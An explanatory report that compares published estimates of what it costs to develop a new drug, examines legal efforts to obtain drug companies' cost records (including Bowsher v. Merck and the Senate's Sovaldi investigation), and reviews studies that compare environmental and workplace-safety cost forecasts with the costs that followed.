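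For each of the nine companies that had developed the 13 drugs, the researchers divided all the money the company had raised by the number of its drugs that had been approved, so the result included the cost of its failures. The median was $304.1 million per approved drug and the mean was $623.5 million. Capitalised at 10.5 per cent, the median was $873.7 million and the mean was $1,038.2 million.

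The two medians come from different companies, so the gap between them is not the cost of capital for a typical start-up. The median before capitalisation was Krystal Biotech's $304 million, which rose to $460 million with capitalisation. Krystal won approval less than six years after raising its first money. The median after capitalisation was bluebird bio's $874 million, up from $449 million before capitalisation. Its first funding came 19 years before its latest approval.

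With only nine companies, a single company can change the result a great deal. Argenx raised $2.2 billion per approved drug and was testing its main drug against 11 further conditions. Without it, the mean out-of-pocket cost falls from $624 million to $431 million. Stemline Therapeutics had the lowest figure, $143.9 million. The database records no fundraising by Stemline between May 2013, 16 months before the first trial of its drug, and the drug's approval more than five years later. Either Stemline paid for every trial with money it already had, or the database missed some of its later funding.

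Odouard and colleagues were reassured that their capitalised estimate of about $874 million was close to the $879 million from Sertkaya and colleagues, but their figure is a median and the other is a mean. The start-ups' mean cost was about a fifth higher than Sertkaya and colleagues' mean, both with and without the cost of capital. That is still fairly close for such different methods. However, the start-up study leaves out companies that never got a drug approved, so the true cost per approval is probably higher.

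### Comparing the estimates

The table gives each result in millions of dollars, at the prices the source used. The first two cost columns cover spending on the approved drug alone. The next two add spending on failed drugs, and the last two also include the cost of capital.

| Study | Annual return | Approved drug only, median | Approved drug only, mean | With failures, median | With failures, mean | Capitalised, median | Capitalised, mean |
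|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and Mailankody (2017) | 7% | – | – | 648 | – | 780 | 944 |
| Wouters and colleagues (2020, corrected) | 10.5% | 319 | 374 | – | – | 1,142 | 1,559 |
| Sertkaya and colleagues (2024) | 11% | – | 173 | – | 516 | – | 879 |
| Mulcahy and colleagues (2025) | 8.1% | 150 | 369 | – | – | 708 | 1,310 |
| Odouard and colleagues (2025) | 10.5% | – | – | 304 | 624 | 874 | 1,038 |
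| Tufts (2014) | 10.5% | – | – | – | 1,395 | – | 2,558 |

The Tufts estimate is about $2.8 billion in 2018 prices, roughly four times the median of $708 million from Mulcahy and colleagues. But Tufts reports a mean and uses a higher rate of return. Mulcahy and colleagues' mean is $1.51 billion at a rate of 11 per cent, slightly above the Tufts rate, so the choice of average and the rate of return account for nearly two-fifths of the gap.

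The estimate also depends on the choice of success rates. When Wouters and colleagues replaced their main success rates with two other published sets, their mean rose to about $2 billion. When they used separate rates for each type of disease, it rose to $2.3 billion, because many drugs in their sample were for cancer, and cancer drugs often fail. None of these results depended on the rate that later needed correction. They preferred their main source because it was larger and more recent, and because the alternatives came from researchers with ties to the industry.

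An estimate that uses different assumptions about failure can exceed the Tufts figure. *Delivering the precision oncology paradigm* put the capitalised cost of a new cancer medicine at a mean of $4.4 billion and a median of $3.2 billion, in a sample of 86. That median is about four times Prasad and Mailankody's, although both studies covered cancer drugs.

Research before human trials explains another part of the gap. Tufts put it at 42.9 per cent of the capitalised total. Wouters and colleagues found direct figures for this work for only 19 of their 63 drugs, and its median share was 12.4 per cent. They thought these figures were probably too low, because many companies do not assign discovery costs to particular drugs. Applying the Tufts share to every drug raised their mean from $1,336 million to $2,215 million, in figures that predate the 2022 correction.

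These adjustments overlap, so their effects cannot be added. But each is large enough to close much of the gap, so the gap alone is not evidence that the firms in the Tufts survey inflated their costs.

### Small firms, acquisitions and shared spending

A company with one product is the easiest to study because nearly all its R&D spending is for that product, while a company with fifty projects may report only a total. As a result, Wouters, McKee and Luyten found data mainly from smaller firms, and drugs for rare diseases were among those most likely to have usable figures. Wouters and colleagues later compared research costs with drug prices, and that study has the same weakness because it used 60 of the same 63 drugs.

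Mulcahy and colleagues found that companies outside the top 20 spent 38 per cent more per patient-month than those in it. Smaller companies may still spend less per drug if they run smaller trials.

The consultancy Deloitte made annual estimates from the accounts of the 12 largest drug companies. Its mean for 2019 was $1,981 million per new medicine, according to *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021), a review funded by a European drug industry federation. This is closer to the Tufts estimate than most of the other reconstructions are, even though Deloitte's sample included cheaper new versions of existing drugs.

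Acquisitions cause a different problem. Suppose a start-up spends $100 million on a drug and sells it to a large company for $1 billion, and the buyer then spends $200 million on trials. The research has cost $300 million. A researcher who adds the purchase price to the buyer's trial spending will get $1.2 billion, and one who counts only the trial spending will get $200 million. The price is a poor guide to past spending because it also reflects the profits the buyer expects.

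No study fully solves this. Wouters, McKee and Luyten counted licence fees and similar payments when companies recorded them as R&D, but did not collect the original developer's costs. Mulcahy and colleagues relied on companies' own distinction between R&D expenses and the cost of acquired projects. Odouard and colleagues avoided acquisitions, but this excluded most of the drugs they had started with. Three of the remaining drugs had begun in universities, whose spending they could not count.

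Filings that give spending by drug may still report overheads as a single sum. Wouters, McKee and Luyten followed a common convention and divided overheads in proportion to direct spending, so a drug with 40 per cent of a company's direct costs also received 40 per cent of its overheads. Companies also tended to report one annual sum per drug, which could include trials for uses that the FDA had not yet approved.

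Anyone can read an SEC filing for free, but Mulcahy and colleagues and Odouard and colleagues also used commercial databases, and Sertkaya and colleagues used private contract data. These sources do not depend on what companies choose to report in a cost survey, but an ordinary reader cannot check them.

### The remaining gap with Tufts

Estimates built from public records make it hard to defend $2.6 billion as the cost of a typical new drug, especially one from a small company. They do not show that the figure is wrong as an average for drugs that large companies discovered themselves, because public records contain the least information about those drugs.

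Sertkaya and colleagues put the average cost of human trials before approval at $117.4 million per drug, while the latest Tufts study put it at $339.3 million. The first figure may be too low, because the databases lack some early trials and some trials outside the United States. But the gap is nearly threefold, and both figures cover only money that companies actually spent, before any adjustment for failures or the cost of capital.

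The number of patients may explain much of the difference. Dividing the cost of each phase by its cost per patient shows that the drugs in Sertkaya and colleagues' estimate had about 2,100 trial participants each, at an average of about $55,000 per person. The drugs in the 2003 Tufts study had an average of 5,303 participants. If the later Tufts drugs had a similar number, their trials cost about $64,000 per person, which is not much higher. But if they had only 2,500 participants each, the companies were reporting about $136,000 per person, which would be hard to reconcile with the contracts. The later sample's average number of participants would therefore show whether the surveyed firms ran larger trials or reported much higher costs per patient.

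The cost of early research is less settled. Companies rarely assign it to individual drugs in their filings, trial registries do not cover it, and Sertkaya and colleagues had to take their figure from Tufts. Internal company records could help. The US Senate obtained some for the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir, but records for one drug cannot show what laboratories spend on all the candidates that never reach a patient.

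## Legal access to drug companies' cost records

Governments buy a large share of drug companies' medicines, and some have used their position as customers or lawmakers to demand the companies' cost records. In the United States, the government's auditor fought for research records in court and lost. A Senate committee later obtained thousands of internal documents about one drug, and the public insurance programme Medicare now collects data on research costs but keeps it secret.

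### The Merck case

In 1973 the drug company Merck signed four contracts to supply medicines to the Department of Defense and the Veterans' Administration. Federal law required each contract to let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, examine any "directly pertinent" records. In *Bowsher v. Merck & Co.* (1983), the US Supreme Court decided which records met that description.

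The audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), had first tried to get the information with the companies' consent. Senator Gaylord Nelson had been urging it since 1971 to look into drug companies' costs, and in 1973 the GAO proposed a voluntary study. Merck and five other companies agreed to help with background information, but Merck worried about handing over cost data without a firm promise of confidentiality. The GAO was willing to keep companies and products anonymous, but Nelson and Senator Edward Kennedy insisted on publication. In August 1974 the GAO sent formal demands to all six companies, and Merck went to court.

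The GAO did not suspect Merck of overcharging. Each contract price was the lowest Merck charged anyone for that product at the time. The auditors wanted the records partly to study the industry as a whole, which the Court accepted as a legitimate purpose.

Almost nine years after the demand, the Supreme Court ruled that the GAO could see Merck's direct costs, such as raw materials, factory labour, quality control and delivery, but not what Merck spent on research, marketing, distribution and administration, unless Merck had assigned part of that spending to the contracts. Bristol Laboratories, which had received the same demand, did not contest access to its manufacturing costs. The government's lawyer told the Court in 1981 that the only issue in Bristol's case was access to records of the other four kinds of spending.

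Research records were the main point of dispute because a company's research spending does not belong to one product or one customer. The government argued that Merck's research records were pertinent to the contracts because Merck used the government's payments to help fund research. The Court replied that the same payments might also help buy raw materials for a different drug or shares in another company, so this argument would leave hardly any record private. Congress had added the word "directly" to the law in 1951 to limit what the amendment's sponsor called "snooping". The Court also thought any division of research costs among products would be "somewhat arbitrary".

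Direct costs alone are little help in judging whether a drug's price is fair. The government suggested that they might make up as little as 9 per cent of the price. Justice Byron White, who dissented in part, would have let the GAO see research records whenever it could show that the costs had probably had a direct and substantial effect on the price. He also objected that the ruling let a company's accounting methods determine what the auditors could see. The majority replied that any research costs a company had assigned to a product were a windfall for the government. This does not answer White's objection, because under the ruling a company that wants to keep its research costs private has a reason not to assign them to products.

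Wider access might not have produced a cost for each drug. In 1972 the Comptroller General told Congress that trying to divide such costs among individual drugs would be "a waste of time".

The ruling concerned the wording of a law, and Merck accepted that Congress could require suppliers to disclose all their cost records as a condition of government business. The Court also noted that a supplier whose costs the government reimburses has no grounds for complaint, because an auditor must be able to check its claims. Feldman (1984) argued in *The Comptroller General's Authority to Examine Contractor Books and Records* that Congress needed to reform the law.

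### The Senate investigation of Sovaldi

Gilead Sciences acquired sofosbuvir, a treatment for the viral liver infection hepatitis C, by buying a smaller company, Pharmasset, for $11.2 billion. It launched the drug as Sovaldi in December 2013 at $84,000 for a 12-week course. In July 2014 Senators Ron Wyden and Charles Grassley wrote to Gilead to ask how it had set the price. Their staff reviewed more than 20,000 pages of Gilead's internal documents and interviewed more than 100 people. The Senate Finance Committee published the results in *The Price of Sovaldi and Its Impact on the U.S. Health Care System* (2015).

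Pharmasset had spent $62.4 million researching sofosbuvir, later sold as Sovaldi, between 2008 and 2011. Gilead put its research spending for 2012 to 2014 at $880.3 million, which was partly an estimate because 2014 was not over. The total is roughly $940 million, but Gilead's figure covered both sofosbuvir on its own and three combinations with other drugs. One of these combinations became Harvoni, Gilead's next hepatitis C treatment. The Senate staff repeatedly asked for the cost of Sovaldi alone, but Gilead never supplied it.

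About 70 per cent of the $880 million went on clinical studies. Nearly all the rest was for staff, facilities and other overheads, which Gilead said it did not track by drug. It estimated these costs from the share of its employees who worked on the treatments.

Other records give a rough idea of the missing figure. Sovaldi's official label lists six phase III trials totaling 1,947 patients. At the average cost per patient that Sertkaya and colleagues found in trial contracts, those trials would have cost about $104 million. Shortly before the sale, Pharmasset had forecast $125.6 million for its planned phase III trials. Gilead reported $619 million for clinical studies of all four treatments, so a large part of that probably went to the combinations and to other trials of sofosbuvir. Gilead may also have paid much more per patient than the average, and only its own records could show how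 much more.

The documents revealed more about the price. According to the Senate Finance Committee, Gilead spent eight months setting it and focused on getting the largest market share at the highest price for as long as possible. Research spending and the return on the Pharmasset purchase "were not key considerations".

Healio (2016) reported that Gilead disagreed with the findings and said it had been "cooperative and transparent". In a later filing quoted by BioSpace, Gilead disagreed with "many of the conclusions". Fortune's *Senate Accuses Gilead of Putting Profits Ahead of Hep C Patients* (2015) gives the company's more specific defence, which was that the new drugs cost less than earlier treatments after discounts and that they saved money by preventing liver failure and transplants.

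That argument concerns what the drug is worth to patients and insurers, and it could be right whatever the research cost. The industry usually argues instead that high prices reflect the cost of research, as PBS's *Maker of $1,000 hepatitis C pill was focused on profits, not patients* reported alongside Gilead's response. The Senate's evidence counts heavily against this usual argument for Sovaldi, but it covers one company's decision about one family of drugs, so it cannot show how other companies set their prices.

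The House of Representatives Committee on Oversight and Reform completed a broader investigation of drug prices in December 2021. Its staff reported that 14 leading drug companies spent $577 billion on dividends and share buybacks between 2016 and 2020, about $56 billion more than on R&D. The comparison suggests that these companies could have afforded more research, but it does not show what any drug cost to develop, or whether investors would have financed the research without the prospect of those payments.

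### Research costs in Medicare negotiations

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 allowed Medicare to negotiate the prices of some drugs it pays for. The manufacturer of a drug selected for negotiation must report what it spent on research and development and how much of that spending it has recouped. A manufacturer that withholds required information can face a fine of $1 million a day. Congress gave Medicare access to the kind of record that the GAO had failed to obtain from Merck.

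Medicare's form also defines the research spending a manufacturer should count: early research, human trials, trials that the FDA required after approval, failed or abandoned products related to the drug, and other research directly connected with the drug. Medicare then compares the total with the drug's net revenue since launch to judge whether the manufacturer has recouped its costs.

Each of these choices favours one side. Tufts spread the cost of all failed candidates over the drugs that succeeded, whereas the form counts only failures related to the selected drug, so the form will usually give a lower figure. Comparing research costs with revenue also makes companies appear to recoup those costs sooner than they do. Suppose a drug cost $1 billion to develop and has brought in $3 billion, of which the company spent $2.5 billion on manufacturing and marketing. By Medicare's test, the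 company has recouped its research costs three times over, but it has only $500 million left to cover them.

The company certifies that its answers are complete and accurate, which is weaker evidence than an independent audit. Medicare's negotiators can use the research cost figure, but outsiders cannot check it or use it to settle public disputes. The law requires Medicare to publish an explanation of each negotiated price, but it also protects companies' proprietary information, and Medicare treats research costs as proprietary. Under its guidance, Medicare may state that a manufacturer has recouped its research costs without giving the amount.

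### The 2019 transparency resolution

The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization, adopted a resolution on the transparency of medicine markets in May 2019. It urged governments to publish the net prices they pay, after discounts. It asked them to support access to clinical trial costs only if those costs were already public or companies volunteered them. Germany, Hungary and the United Kingdom still dissociated themselves from the resolution.

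The resolution did not bind governments or companies, so companies could continue to keep their trial costs secret.

### Objections to disclosure

Companies regard detailed costs as trade secrets. A rival that saw a company's current research budget might work out which drugs the company was prioritizing or how much it would pay for trials. This is a good reason to delay publishing costs while a drug is in development. The reason is weaker once the drug is on sale, because rivals can then read about its main trials on the label.

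The Merck judgment treated privacy as covering more than trade secrets. Opening Merck's research records would have exposed much of its business with customers other than the government. A regulator can avoid much of this intrusion by asking for the cost of named trials instead of access to all the company's books.

The other main objection is that many research costs cannot be assigned to one drug. A laboratory's running costs, for example, are shared by every compound it studies, so no legal power can uncover a true share for each drug. Even Gilead, when asked about a single family of drugs, had to resort to counting employees to divide up its costs.

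This objection applies much less to human trials, since firms in the Tufts surveys could report those costs for individual drugs. Companies could therefore report trial costs for each drug and list shared costs separately, with the rule they used to divide them. Companies might choose different rules, but readers could still redo the calculation.

### Several costs for one drug

Of these attempts, only the Senate investigation let outsiders examine the research costs of a particular drug, sofosbuvir. People who have read its findings still disagree about how much the drug cost to develop.

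The National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare (2016), a US advocacy group, put the research cost at $62.4 million and said the findings rebutted the industry's defence of its prices. That figure covers Pharmasset's spending but not the final trials that Gilead paid for. Hu, Eynikel and colleagues (2020), in *Supplementary protection certificates and their impact on access to medicines in Europe*, described Gilead's research investment as "unknown" and instead used the price it paid for Pharmasset.

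| What is counted | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pharmasset's research on sofosbuvir | $62 million |
| Pharmasset's research plus its forecast for the phase III trials | $188 million |
| Pharmasset's research plus Gilead's on all four treatments | about $940 million |
| The purchase of Pharmasset plus Gilead's research | about $12.1 billion |

All four figures are based on the same documents, but the largest is almost 200 times the smallest. None includes the cost of capital or of Gilead's own unsuccessful work on hepatitis C. In 2011, for example, Gilead had to change two trials because of side effects in patients taking one of its experimental drugs.

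The purchase of Pharmasset was a real cost to Gilead, but it is a poor justification for the price of Sovaldi, because an acquisition price reflects the profits the buyer expects, and those depend on the drug's price. Morgan Stanley, which advised Pharmasset, calculated that the company would be worth $290 a share if it could charge $72,000 for a course of treatment. Gilead paid $137 a share, and Pharmasset's own forecasts at the time assumed $36,000 a course.

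Hu and colleagues had a better reason to use the purchase price. They asked whether Gilead needed a longer monopoly in Europe to recover its investment, and a high estimate of that investment made their case harder to prove. Sales of Sovaldi still passed the purchase price within three years.

The choice of definition matters little for that question. Gilead's hepatitis C drugs brought in $12.4 billion in 2014, more than the largest cost in the table. Manufacturing took very little of the revenue, since Pharmasset had expected it to cost 0.9 per cent of the price of a $50,000 course. Marketing and tax would have taken more, but sales in the first nine months of 2015 added $14.3 billion.

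The cost of developing a drug like sofosbuvir (Sovaldi) depends heavily on whether it includes the price of acquiring the drug, spending on failed drugs and the cost of capital. The Senate staff asked Gilead for its costs without first specifying which of these to count. Even if Gilead had supplied the missing figure for Sovaldi alone, its critics could have quoted it and its defenders could have replied that it left out the failures.

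## Environmental cost forecasts compared with later costs

Outsiders need spending records to check what a drug company says it spent on research. They can check a compliance cost forecast another way, by waiting until the rule takes effect and seeing what it costs. Researchers have done this for dozens of rules, most on pollution or workplace safety. The forecasts were too high more often than too low, but most came from government agencies, not industry.

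### How a retrospective study works

A researcher's choice of which forecast to test can decide the result. A 1986 forecast by the research institute RAND generally overestimated the cost of phasing out CFCs. By 1988, after intense work on substitutes, the EPA had a new forecast with two scenarios, one about right and the other too low. Harrington and colleagues tested the 1986 forecast because it had more influence on the US decision to sign the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs. They therefore recorded an overestimate, which they would not have found with the 1988 forecast.

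Morgenstern (2018) notes in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* that confidentiality makes a rule's actual costs to firms hard to observe directly, so researchers often rely on surveys or changes in product prices. To estimate what firms would have done without the rule, researchers can compare the plants it covers with similar plants it doesn't. That comparison can go wrong if both groups sell in the same market, because raising one group's costs may also change what the other group does.

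The researcher then has to make the two figures comparable by adjusting for inflation, changes to the rule and non-compliance. Suppose an agency forecasts that a rule will cost firms $100 million a year in 2010 prices, and ten years later a survey finds that they are spending $90 million a year. Prices have risen by 25 per cent, so that is $72 million in 2010 prices, 28 per cent below the forecast. But the government exempted a fifth of the firms just before it issued the rule, which should have cut the forecast to $80 million. A tenth of the remaining firms are also ignoring the rule. If they complied at the same cost as the others, spending would be $80 million, the same as the corrected forecast.

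### Total cost and unit cost

Suppose a regulator expects 100 plants to spend $2 million each on new equipment, but only 60 plants need it, and each of those spends $2 million. The forecast total of $200 million is two-thirds higher than the actual $120 million, but the forecast unit cost, or cost per plant, is correct. If the other 40 plants were already clean, the rule also removed less pollution than the regulator expected.

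Harrington and colleagues treated these questions separately when they compared agency forecasts for 25 rules with later estimates. Eighteen were US federal rules, four came from California and three came from other countries. The table shows their results. Its last two rows, based on the study's appendix, separate rules that rely on economic incentives, such as tradable permits or congestion charges, from the rest.

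| Forecast | Too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution reduction | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Unit cost, all 25 rules | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Unit cost, 8 incentive rules | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit cost, 17 other rules | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The study's abstract says that forecasts of total cost were too low for six rules. This appears to be an error, because the detailed results show only two such rules, both small, and six others for which the researchers could not tell whether the forecast was too low.

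Of the 12 rules whose total cost was overestimated, seven also had an overestimated unit cost. For the other five, the unit cost estimate was accurate or too low, and the total was too high for another reason, usually that firms cut pollution by less than the agency expected. For one of the 12, the second phase of the US limits on sulphur dioxide from power plants, the researchers compared the 1990 forecast with newer forecasts instead of measured outcomes, because the phase began in 2000, after the study appeared.

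Agencies overestimated the unit cost of nearly every incentive rule, but their forecasts for the other 17 rules showed no consistent bias. Firms under an incentive rule can choose the cheapest way to cut pollution, and the agency may not have considered that method in its forecast. The sample may also be unusual, because economists like incentive rules and do most of the retrospective studies. Harrington and colleagues worried that they had inadvertently selected rules especially prone to overestimates.

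A larger review, by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in 2005, found a weaker pattern. It compared forecast costs with later costs for 40 federal rules, nine of which it took from Harrington and colleagues. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) reports that 16 of the forecasts were too high, 12 too low and 12 about right.

A cost forecast can also be close in total but far off for individual industries. Ontario's environment ministry forecast that a programme to monitor industrial waste water would cost 43.6 million Canadian dollars, and it cost 50.9 million. The forecast for metal mines was about three and a half times the actual cost, while power companies paid almost twice what the ministry had expected.

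### Forecasts by industry

Harrington and colleagues left out industry's own forecasts because firms may exaggerate them on purpose. There is less evidence on those forecasts, but it points more clearly to overestimates. Simpson describes a 1980 study by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett that compared forecast and actual capital spending for five rules. Industry's forecasts were too high for four of the rules, and the EPA's were too high for three. Another study found that the EPA predicted price rises from vehicle and fuel rules more accurately than industry did.

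In 1997, Hart Hodges examined cost forecasts for 12 environmental and workplace safety rules. All 12 were too high, and 11 were more than double the later cost. Hodges also published the comparisons in an article with Eban Goodstein. Harrington and colleagues objected that some of the comparisons used a later forecast instead of measured costs. They also thought Hodges and Goodstein had paid too little attention to what firms would have done without the rules.

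Campaigners have claimed more than the studies support. Public Citizen's *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004) claims that actual costs have rarely if ever reached the regulator's forecast, and have never reached industry's. The budget office's 12 underestimates contradict the first claim. The second doesn't fit the 1980 study, in which industry overestimated capital costs for only four of the five rules.

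Official forecasts also sometimes rely on industry's figures, so they are not always an independent check on industry's forecasts. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, estimated the cost of limiting formaldehyde in foundries, it started from a consultants' study for the Formaldehyde Institute, an industry body. Public Citizen reports that the institute had no members representing foundries, and that OSHA's own consultants visited only two of about 4,000 foundries. OSHA changed several assumptions after unions and others sent in evidence, but it still forecast a cost of $11.4 million a year. The Office of Technology Assessment later put the actual cost at about $6 million.

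### The vinyl chloride forecasts

Manufacturers make the plastic PVC from a gas called vinyl chloride. In 1974, after doctors linked the gas to a rare liver cancer in factory workers, OSHA proposed a limit of "no detectable level" in workplace air. Critics of industry often cite this case as a false alarm about the cost of regulation.

Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, an advocacy site's list of industry warnings, includes many of the best-known statements. The Society of the Plastics Industry said none of its members could operate under a standard that a federal research institute had recommended. Raymond Abramowitz of Hooker Chemical said the company could not meet OSHA's proposal and keep its plants running. A separate entry on the site, *Quote*, adds that he predicted at least 50,000 job losses, but it cites a book, *Deceit and Denial*, rather than the record of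 the hearing at which he spoke.

Neither statement is a forecast of what the final rule would cost. OSHA set a limit of one part per million averaged over eight hours, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Society of the Plastics Indus. v. OSHA* (1975) records. The industry also predicted that a complete shutdown of vinyl chloride fabrication would eliminate 2.2 million jobs. The plants stayed open, so nobody can compare that figure with an outcome.

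The documented numerical overestimates came from OSHA's consultants, and Harrington and colleagues describe two of them. One consultant thought the limit of one part per million was infeasible and estimated that weaker limits would cost about $100 million a year. Researchers at the Wharton School later put the cost of the one-part-per-million limit at about $20 million a year. The other forecast, which the Office of Technology Assessment considered the most credible, was $1 billion in total. The Office estimated that firms actually spent $228 million to $278 million. Within a year of the rule, the industry had a new "stripping" process, unforeseen in OSHA's analysis, that improved PVC production and reduced workers' exposure.

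Industry's warnings were still badly wrong about what factories could do. Notes of an industry meeting on 24 May 1974, *Vinyl Chloride Safety Association Meeting* (1974), provide some evidence about whether the warnings were also dishonest. The companies took turns giving the highest exposure they thought they could accept. Members generally thought they could meet an average of about 25 parts per million, and some suggested 10 or 15.

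If the companies privately thought 25 parts per million was achievable, they probably believed that one part per million was not. But the notes are harder to reconcile with another claim on the Cry Wolf Project's list, that anything below 50 parts per million was uneconomic. The speaker may have been exaggerating, or may have meant a ceiling that exposure should never exceed, which would be higher than an average. Some members at the May meeting mentioned ceilings of 40 or 50.

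The courts did not settle the question of cost. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in January 1975, but Environmental Law Reporter (1975) noted that the court focused on the danger to workers and dealt "almost cursorily" with whether industry could comply.

### Two other industry forecasts

In 1994 California's air regulator forecast that its low-emission vehicle standard would add an average of $114 to the cost of a car, while an industry forecast was $788. The regulator's 1998 survey found an actual cost of $83. Harrington and colleagues took these figures from a presentation by one of the regulator's officials, so both the comparison and the measured cost come from one side of the dispute. In 1994 the regulator also disagreed about indirect costs with Sierra Research, a firm the car industry had hired, and the later studies of the standard disagreed about them too. The survey result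 therefore shows that the industry forecast was wrong only if both figures include the same kinds of cost.

A forecast from 1977, when OSHA proposed a general policy for chemicals that cause cancer, provides better evidence of deliberate selection. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, based its cost estimate on seven chemicals out of thousands of suspected carcinogens. According to Public Citizen, the council chose them to show the maximum burden and admitted under cross-examination that other choices could have led to different estimates. The council may have estimated the cost for each chemical honestly, but seven extreme cases cannot represent the cost of the whole policy.

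### Why forecasts are too high

Innovation is the most popular explanation for why forecasts were too high, but it works only if the cheaper method was not available when the analyst made the forecast. This was true of CFC substitutes. In 1986 nobody had the technology to commercially produce HFC-134a, the refrigerant that most new American cars have used in their air conditioners since 1991. Innovation doesn't explain the formaldehyde forecast, because OSHA's analysis overlooked existing low-formaldehyde materials that foundries could use.

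Costs sometimes fall below forecasts without any new technology. Officials once estimated that a proposed limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. After the limit took effect, farmers found ways to protect their herds and had to destroy three cattle.

Innovation also takes time, which complicates the usual complaint that industry exaggerates the cost of regulation. If firms' protests delay a rule by two years, engineers may use that time to find a cheaper way to comply. The original forecast then looks much too high, although it might have been about right if the rule had taken effect immediately.

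A forecast can also look too high if the agency weakens the rule after estimating its cost. Morgenstern and Marc Landy studied 12 EPA rules and found that the agency made cost-saving changes to every one during drafting. Harrington and colleagues believe that agencies often don't update their forecasts after such changes, especially those made in the last few days, but they had only anecdotal evidence. A researcher can check this for a particular rule by comparing the version the analysts costed with the version the agency issued.

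Companies may spend less than forecast because they do not fully comply with a rule, so low spending alone does not show that the required clean-up was cheap. Pollution measurements or inspection records can reveal incomplete compliance. OSHA's consultant expected three steel companies to spend about $91 million to reduce emissions from coke ovens, but a later survey found that they had spent $5 million to $7 million. A major reason for the difference was that the companies had not fully complied. OSHA also forecast $150 million of capital spending to reduce workers' exposure to lead. Companies spent $20 million, relying mostly on hygiene and protective gear, and in 1994 the air in their plants still contained more lead than the rule allowed.

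Strategic exaggeration is the hardest explanation to prove, because a firm can also overestimate costs for ordinary reasons. Engineers may not want to spend months looking for the cheapest way to meet a draft rule that could still change, so they quote the price of equipment already on the market. Agencies also have reason to estimate high, because an underestimate can weaken a rule in court. The EPA's water pollution office routinely tried to estimate an upper bound on costs.

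Cost forecasts can rise while a rule is being drafted even if everyone is honest, because firms that spot an underestimate will complain, but few people have a reason to complain about an overestimate. Harrington and colleagues suspect that OSHA would have corrected its formaldehyde error if it had made the rule look too cheap. Similar incentives may help explain why public building projects tend to cost more than forecast, even though they also benefit from new technology. The agency and its contractors both want the project to go ahead, so neither has much reason to point out a low estimate.

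### The case against a general bias

Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argues that a majority of overestimates does not prove that forecasts are biased. Suppose an agency forecasts a cost of $100 million for each of ten rules. Nine cost $80 million each and one costs $280 million. The agency has overestimated nine of the ten costs, but the total is $1 billion, exactly as forecast.

Compliance costs may well follow this lopsided pattern. A rule's total cost is its unit cost multiplied by the number of plants or products it affects, and occasionally both are high. Simpson shows that if each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, nearly 60 per cent of rules will cost less than the average. An unbiased forecaster would then overestimate about three in five costs. The budget office's results, 16 overestimates and 12 underestimates, are close to that. Harrington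 and colleagues' results, 12 overestimates and two underestimates, are further from it, but their sample is small and not random.

He also objects to averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, the best forecast is $100 million. That forecast is either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it, and the average of the two ratios is 1.33. A reader might conclude that forecasts are a third too high even though they are right on average.

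Simpson's own test used 18 rules for which he could find usable figures. He fitted a straight line relating the rules' later costs to their forecasts. If forecasts are unbiased, the line should pass through zero and have a slope of one, so that an extra $100 million in the forecast goes with an extra $100 million in actual cost. The slope was 0.95, and neither the slope nor the intercept differed from its expected value by more than chance could explain.

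This is weak evidence that forecasts are unbiased. The margin of error allows a slope of anywhere between about 0.77 and 1.13, so the test could easily miss a moderate overestimate. Only one of the 18 rules came from the EPA, and eight came from the Netherlands, where good statistics may have made forecasts unusually accurate. Individual errors were large in both directions. One rule cost almost five times its forecast, and another cost less than a tenth of its forecast. Simpson concludes that the main problem may be inaccuracy rather than bias. He left industry's forecasts out of the test, so the result is not evidence that those are unbiased.

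Morgenstern's 2018 review covers nine newer studies with 34 comparisons between forecast and outcome, and finds a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. Only 12 of the comparisons concern cost. Ten of those forecasts were too high and two were too low, but nine of the ten overestimates come from two studies, one of efficiency standards for five household appliances and the other of a loan programme for water treatment in four states. If each study counts once, three found overestimates and two found underestimates.

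The two studies also have weaknesses. The appliance study credited the standards with every improvement in price and quality beyond the official forecast, including any that would have happened anyway. The loan study's cost figures may reflect how much the treatment plants' operators thought it wise to request.

Both underestimates were for major programmes. One was a rule requiring renewable fuel, where the price of credits at times exceeded the EPA's cost forecast by up to 1,400 per cent, though speculation may have contributed. The other was the second phase of the sulphur dioxide limits. Harrington and colleagues had counted it as an overestimate after comparing the 1990 forecast with newer, lower ones. The later study compared actual costs in 2002 with the cost of the cheapest possible way of complying, which almost a quarter of the generating units had not used.

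The other 22 comparisons concern benefits or effectiveness. Some of these cover a rule to reduce air and water pollution from pulp and paper mills. Researchers compared mills covered by the rule with mills that were not. Emissions of chloroform, a toxic by-product, fell almost exactly as the EPA had predicted. Emissions of benzene and similar compounds fell by about half the predicted amount, and fine particles did not fall significantly. These results do not show whether the EPA's cost forecast was right, but if the mills spent less than forecast, part of the saving may have come from pollution they did not remove.

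### The mercury rule for power plants

In 2011 the EPA issued limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from coal- and oil-fired power plants. It forecast that the limits would cost $9.6 billion a year. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the agency should have considered cost before deciding to regulate, but the limits stayed in force while the agency considered it.

The same year, James Staudt, an engineering consultant, estimated in a court declaration that the rule was costing about $2 billion a year. He argued that power companies had needed less of the most expensive equipment than the EPA expected, and that natural gas had become cheaper. Power industry trade groups later said their members had spent more than $18 billion to comply.

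The trade groups' $18 billion is a total for several years, while the other two figures are annual. If companies spent all of it on equipment and paid for that over 15 years at 7 per cent interest, it would come to about $2 billion a year before running costs. The total is therefore compatible with Staudt's estimate and gives little support to the $9.6 billion figure.

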